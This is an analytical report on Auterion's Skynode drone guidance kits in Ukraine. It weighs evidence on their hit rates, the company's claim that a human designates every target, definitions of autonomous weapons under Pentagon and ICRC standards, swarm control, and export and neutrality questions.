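There appears to be no public independent trial of Skynode's hit rate, and no Ukrainian unit seems to have published figures for it. Auterion has described its own demonstrations. Militarnyi's *Nemyx System Tested in Germany* reports a December 2025 test in which several drones controlled by Auterion's swarming software, Nemyx, hit two tank models at the same time. In January 2026, according to Auterion's account in Janes, one operator in Florida directed three drones that destroyed three targets. These tests show that the system can work when the company has chosen the day and prepared the range. They also tested coordination between drones, and three hits are little evidence of how often a single drone would miss under Russian jamming.

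Meier says that several entries in the second round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition use his software. Results from that competition would be more independent, but they would measure the whole drone and its crew. To isolate Skynode's contribution, testers would have to fly the same aircraft with and without guidance.

DW's reporter visited the Helsing crew while it was testing the HX-2, the successor to the HF-1. At first the drone's motor would not start because of a problem with the connection to the ground station. It took off on a later attempt, but clouds moved in and the crew had to abandon the test. On its next outing, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and recorded it on video. The video alone would give a very different impression of the drone than DW's report does. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment of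 its performance, a more cautious position than Auterion took at its own launch. No comparable account of Skynode, with failures as well as hits, seems to be public.

Ukrainian units do collect the kind of data that would help. According to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade* (2026), the battalion's staff record and analyse every flight and all the drones, other assets and ammunition they use. If a unit flew both manual and Skynode drones over the same months, such records could show the hit rate per launch for each. But the comparison could be skewed. Commanders might save the guided drones for heavily jammed targets, which would make Skynode look worse than it is, or give them to their best crews, which would make it look better.

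## Human control and Meier's case for supplying the kits

Even a full record of hits and misses would not show who chose the targets. Meier has said since 2024 that a person always chooses them, but his explanation has changed. His moral case for supplying Ukraine relies on the same claim, because he presents Auterion as a company that sells lethal technology within limits.

### From a hard problem to a choice

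When Skynode S launched in June 2024, Meier told Breaking Defense that Auterion did not let software pick targets because that would raise "a whole new set of ethical considerations". According to the same report, he also stressed that the drone could not choose its own targets, a much harder problem technically, legally and morally. Euromaidan Press reports that a year later he told the Financial Times that humans would always select the targets, though he also spoke of a move to "AI-based targeting and swarming".

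Meier was firmest in his July 2026 essay on the Shrike order, where he wrote that "a human designates every target" and called this "a choice, not a technical limitation of the system". He no longer gave technical difficulty as a reason. He didn't say whether Skynode can already pick targets and Auterion keeps the function switched off, or whether Auterion would still have to build it. The difference matters because switching on a finished function takes far less time than developing and testing a new one.

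One plan from 2024 seems to conflict with the promise. Breaking Defense reported that Auterion was working on an upgrade that would home in on radio and radar signals. It suggested that operators could load such a drone with a library of enemy transmissions and send it in the general direction of a radar or jammer to find and destroy it. A person would choose the kind of target and the direction, and the software would choose the particular transmitter. The upgrade may never have reached Ukraine, and Meier might count an order to attack a known radar as designating a target. But the upgrade would break his rule if "every target" is read literally.

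### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Auterion and the press have often called the kits "autonomous". Auterion advertised "fully autonomous flight" in its launch release, and DroneLife wrote that the kits turn manual drones into "AI-driven autonomous weapons". The word is consistent with human target selection if it refers to the flying. A person chooses a truck and marks it, and the drone then steers itself to the truck.

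The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definitions in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on such weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous, and Meier has long compared Skynode to them, so the kit as he describes it is also semi-autonomous.

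The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, also defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without further human intervention. It adds that sensor readings and a "generalized target profile", such as the typical shape of a tank, trigger the strike, so the user can't know in advance who or what the weapon will hit. A Skynode crew knows the target because it has marked one particular object, though it may not know exactly where the strike will land if that object is moving. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to strictly restrict all others. Under its definition, neither the ban nor the restrictions would apply to Skynode unless the software began to select targets itself.

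Neither definition settles how much human control is enough. Before the latest revision of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive did not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive may soon change, because the White House ordered the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

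No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous ones by 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November and could not agree to start negotiating one. The ICRC said it regretted the failure. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. A treaty along the ICRC's lines would probably have applied only to what Auterion might add later, not to today's Skynode.

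### A civilian near the target

If a crew marks a military truck on an empty road and jamming then cuts the link, the pilot can no longer steer the drone away when a civilian walks up to the truck. Meier does not appear to have described any function by which the drone would notice the civilian and break off.

In his essay, Meier wrote that the software automates everything after the human decision "so that jamming cannot undo it". This automation makes the drone useful under jamming, but it also means the crew can't call off the attack once the link is gone.

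That period is short. At 100 km/h, for example, a drone covers a kilometre, the longest tracking distance Meier has claimed, in 36 seconds, and 300 metres in about 11 seconds. An artillery crew can't recall a shell in flight either, and few people would say that the shell chose its target. A Skynode crew may well know more about its target than the gunners do, because the crew has just seen the target on video.

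The laws of war give Meier's rule some support. They require an attacker to verify before an attack that the target is lawful. According to *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, a person who selects the target in advance can complete every part of that duty before deploying the weapon. If the weapon selects its own target, the person can approve a category of target, but the weapon has to pick out the individual one. An attacker must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A crew with no picture from the drone can't see when this happens, and couldn't call off the attack if it did.

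Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or ask the operator for more input. Without a link to the operator, it can only end the attack. It is not publicly known whether Skynode ever does this. The directive covers weapons that the American military develops, buys or uses, while transfers abroad go through a separate approval process. The directive does not bind Ukrainian crews, and it does not obviously apply to the Shrikes, which the Pentagon did not buy.

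Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can keep control of a weapon without watching it if they set limits on its use beforehand. He is defending weapons that choose their own targets, so his argument should apply more easily to Skynode. A commander could allow terminal guidance only where civilians are very unlikely to appear within the next half-minute. That would be real control, but it would come from the Ukrainian army's rules and the crew's judgment rather than from anything Auterion supplies.

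Human selection prevents a drone from choosing to attack civilians on its own. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes a Russian drone that chose its own target on 6 July and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. For a Skynode drone to attack the petrol station deliberately, someone would have had to mark it as the target. People also make such mistakes, and some commit such crimes, but then there is a person to hold responsible.

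### One operator, several drones

In a company release that Autonomy Global reprinted, Meier summed up the January 2026 test in Florida as "One soldier. Three targets. One coordinated strike." He also called having one pilot per drone "obsolete".

Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* includes an image from an earlier exercise in the Pacific, in which an operator has designated four vehicles on a screen. The drones then attacked independently. Meier's promise holds up well at this scale, because a person chose every vehicle and the software handled the flying and coordination.

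Human control gets harder as the numbers of drones and targets grow. Meier told Rozouvan that the software "scales significantly beyond current tests", which had reached at least 20 drones, and Auterion designed it for hundreds. If an operator needs five seconds to examine and mark a target, three targets take 15 seconds and 200 take nearly 17 minutes. By then the first vehicles may have moved. The operator could mark faster and look less carefully, or an army could add operators, which gives up part of the software's advantage. An army may be tempted instead to mark a whole group of targets and let the drones divide them up.

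Marking a group of targets could still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which allows for "specific target groups", but it would not satisfy Meier. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, or who is responsible if the search goes wrong.

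The table applies the three standards to four ways of giving the order. The classifications are an interpretation, since there has been no ruling on these cases under any of the three standards.

| What the person marks | Pentagon definition | ICRC definition | Meier's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Kept |
| Four trucks, each marked separately | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Kept |
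| One column, with software choosing the vehicles | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous | Broken |
| An area, with software choosing any tank in it | Autonomous | Autonomous | Broken |

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone has already done what the last row describes, within an area that a person had drawn on a map.

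It is unclear which row describes Auterion's future swarms. After interviewing Meier, McElroy (2026) wrote in *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive* that each drone in a swarm "makes its own choices" and synchronises with its neighbours. Those could be choices of route and timing, or of which marked vehicle to attack, all of which would respect the rule. A better test of the rule is a drone that arrives to find its truck already burning. It could take another marked vehicle, give up, or look for something similar nearby, and only the last would break Meier's promise. Meier said in the same interview that a human operator still "decides the endpoint and the target", but he did not discuss this case.

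### A limit that software can change

Auterion has promised an update that will let Shrikes swarm, and according to DroneXL, other compatible drones can join a swarm the same way. An Auterion representative told Janes that the long-range Airlogix drones for Ukraine will also be able to use the software. If the human decision is a choice and not a technical limit, Auterion could presumably remove it with an update too, without anyone touching the aircraft.

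Just Security says some weapons are capable of full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". It describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, although an operator makes the final decision. Such a limit is worth having, but the people who set it can remove it, and they may be more inclined to if Russian drones that choose their own targets start to win.

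An American version of Skynode would face an outside check. The directive requires senior approval when a change makes an existing weapon autonomous and for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, with a few exceptions for uses such as defending a base. For the drones in Ukraine, Auterion and the Ukrainian authorities would decide. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, so its policy currently matches Auterion's.

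Meier could answer much of this by putting his rule into a contract or a published company policy. Auterion's *Code of ethics* would be the obvious place, but the version online in November 2025 does not mention target selection.

### The code of ethics and a duty to democracies

In the first half of its short code, Auterion promises to work in areas that benefit society, by building on open standards, contributing its improvements to open-source projects and supporting teaching. In the second half, it promises not to withhold its technology from "democratic institutions that protect the freedoms we enjoy", and to work only with governments that are democratically elected and have a free press. It also promises to avoid technologies whose purposes conflict with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

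Meier's central argument is that selling Auterion's product is one of its ethical commitments, which is an unusual claim for a company to make. He told Breaking Defense that in 2008, in "a more peaceful world", he had been thinking about disaster recovery and navigating cities. The world had since become more dangerous, he said, and if Auterion makes the best operating system for drones, it would be wrong to withhold it, "even from lethal applications".

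Meier's former colleague Romeo Durscher, who was on Auterion's management team in the United States from 2021 to 2023, has criticized this. He told Swissinfo for *Switzerland's drone dilemma* that the company had struggled to sell to fire brigades and other public safety services and needed a bigger market to attract investors. Auterion once had a policy against weapons, which it later rewrote. "Five years ago the coined phrase was we're doing technology for peaceful purposes," Durscher said. He called the new talk of protecting democracy a "feel-good statement".

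Durscher's account of the motive is believable, but it does not refute Meier's argument. Ukraine was invaded and needs weapons, and a supplier who profits from helping may still be right to help. The account does give a reason to doubt how firm the code is, since Auterion already dropped one ethical limit when its market changed. The code is also hard for outsiders to apply. When Swissinfo asked which countries qualify as liberal democracies, Meier would name only Ukraine and the United States.

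The code covers the choice of buyer but has no clause on what happens after delivery. Andrew Reddie, who runs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, told Swissinfo that "as soon as your technology exists, there are risks of spillover", and that export controls are hard to enforce on software. Russia has already used other companies' parts in its drones. Swissinfo notes that Orlan-10 drones contained chips from the Swiss firm U-Blox, and the drone that hit the petrol station carried an Nvidia computer. Russian troops will also recover some Skynodes from crashed drones. Careful choice of customers can't prevent that, though extracting working software from a wreck may be much harder than reusing a chip.

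### Cheap drones and deterrence

Meier argues that democracies can afford cheap drones in very large numbers. He told McElroy that drones are mainly a defensive weapon. "You can't seize territory with it easily," he said, but they can stop an assault more and more efficiently. An enemy that expects its assaults to fail is less likely to begin one, and this is how Meier hopes to "re-establish deterrence that we have lost".

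The argument comes too late for Ukraine in one sense, because deterrence failed in 2022, but it fits the countries that fear being attacked next, which are also Auterion's potential customers. If cheap drones favour whoever is holding ground, they also help Russia keep the Ukrainian territory it has taken, a difficulty Meier does not address in the interview. Russia has its own guided drones, including the V2U, which can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security. The best reply is probably that Russia would build such weapons whatever Auterion did, and that refusing to supply Ukraine would leave only Russia with them. That is a good reason to arm Ukraine, but a weaker reason to expect a more stable peace once everyone has these drones.

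### Open standards and hostile users

In his July essay, Meier wrote that the democratic world should "federate" and does not need to "out-monolith its adversaries". With open standards and shared software, dozens of manufacturers in different countries could work like a single production base. He gave the Shrike as an example.

Anyone can download the open-source PX4 autopilot. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli expert who helped develop the Iron Dome air defence system, told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that anyone, including criminal organisations, could use it to make a weapon. Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*, which reports the RTS findings, adds that the United States had warned its partners in the Middle East that Islamic State could put the software in drones.

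Meier declined to comment to RTS. Auterion replied that thousands of people use and develop the software, that it supports civilian transport and deliveries around the world, and that any technology with both civilian and military uses carries this risk. These points are fair, but Auterion plays down its own part. The company says on its website that it contributed more than 56% of the code added to PX4 in 2020.

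Rubin's objection applies much more to the autopilot than to the strike kit. PX4 keeps an aircraft stable and on course, which is useful to terrorists as well as parcel companies. Auterion sells Skynode's terminal guidance, the software that follows a marked target, as part of a commercial product, so a group that downloads PX4 does not get it. Meier's call for open standards does not require him to give this software away.

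### Swiss neutrality

The free software also began at a Swiss public university. Switzerland is neutral, so it has to treat both sides of a conflict equally, and it does not allow arms exports to countries at war. Auterion moved its headquarters from Zurich to Arlington shortly before announcing Skynode S, but kept a research office in Zurich. The company told Swissinfo that the staff there work only on civilian business. The Swiss economics ministry confirmed that work done in Switzerland remains subject to Swiss export controls wherever a company has its headquarters.

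Separating the staff may satisfy the law, but Auterion's civilian and military products still share a software base, so an improvement that a Zurich engineer makes for a delivery drone could later help a Shrike fly. Officials told RTS that open-source control software did not, at first sight, fall under the export rules. They added that software with military uses is on the list of goods whose export Switzerland banned after Russia's invasion in 2022. Swissinfo called the result a "legal grey area".

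Switzerland's export control authority told Swissinfo that it knew of the matter but does not comment on individual companies. It left ETH Zurich to decide whether any further rules apply to a company that grew out of the university. ETH's vice-president Vanessa Wood replied that Auterion is a private company and that the university has no influence over its business decisions. Priska Seiler Graf, a Social Democrat who chairs the security committee of the lower house of parliament, wants stronger controls on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.
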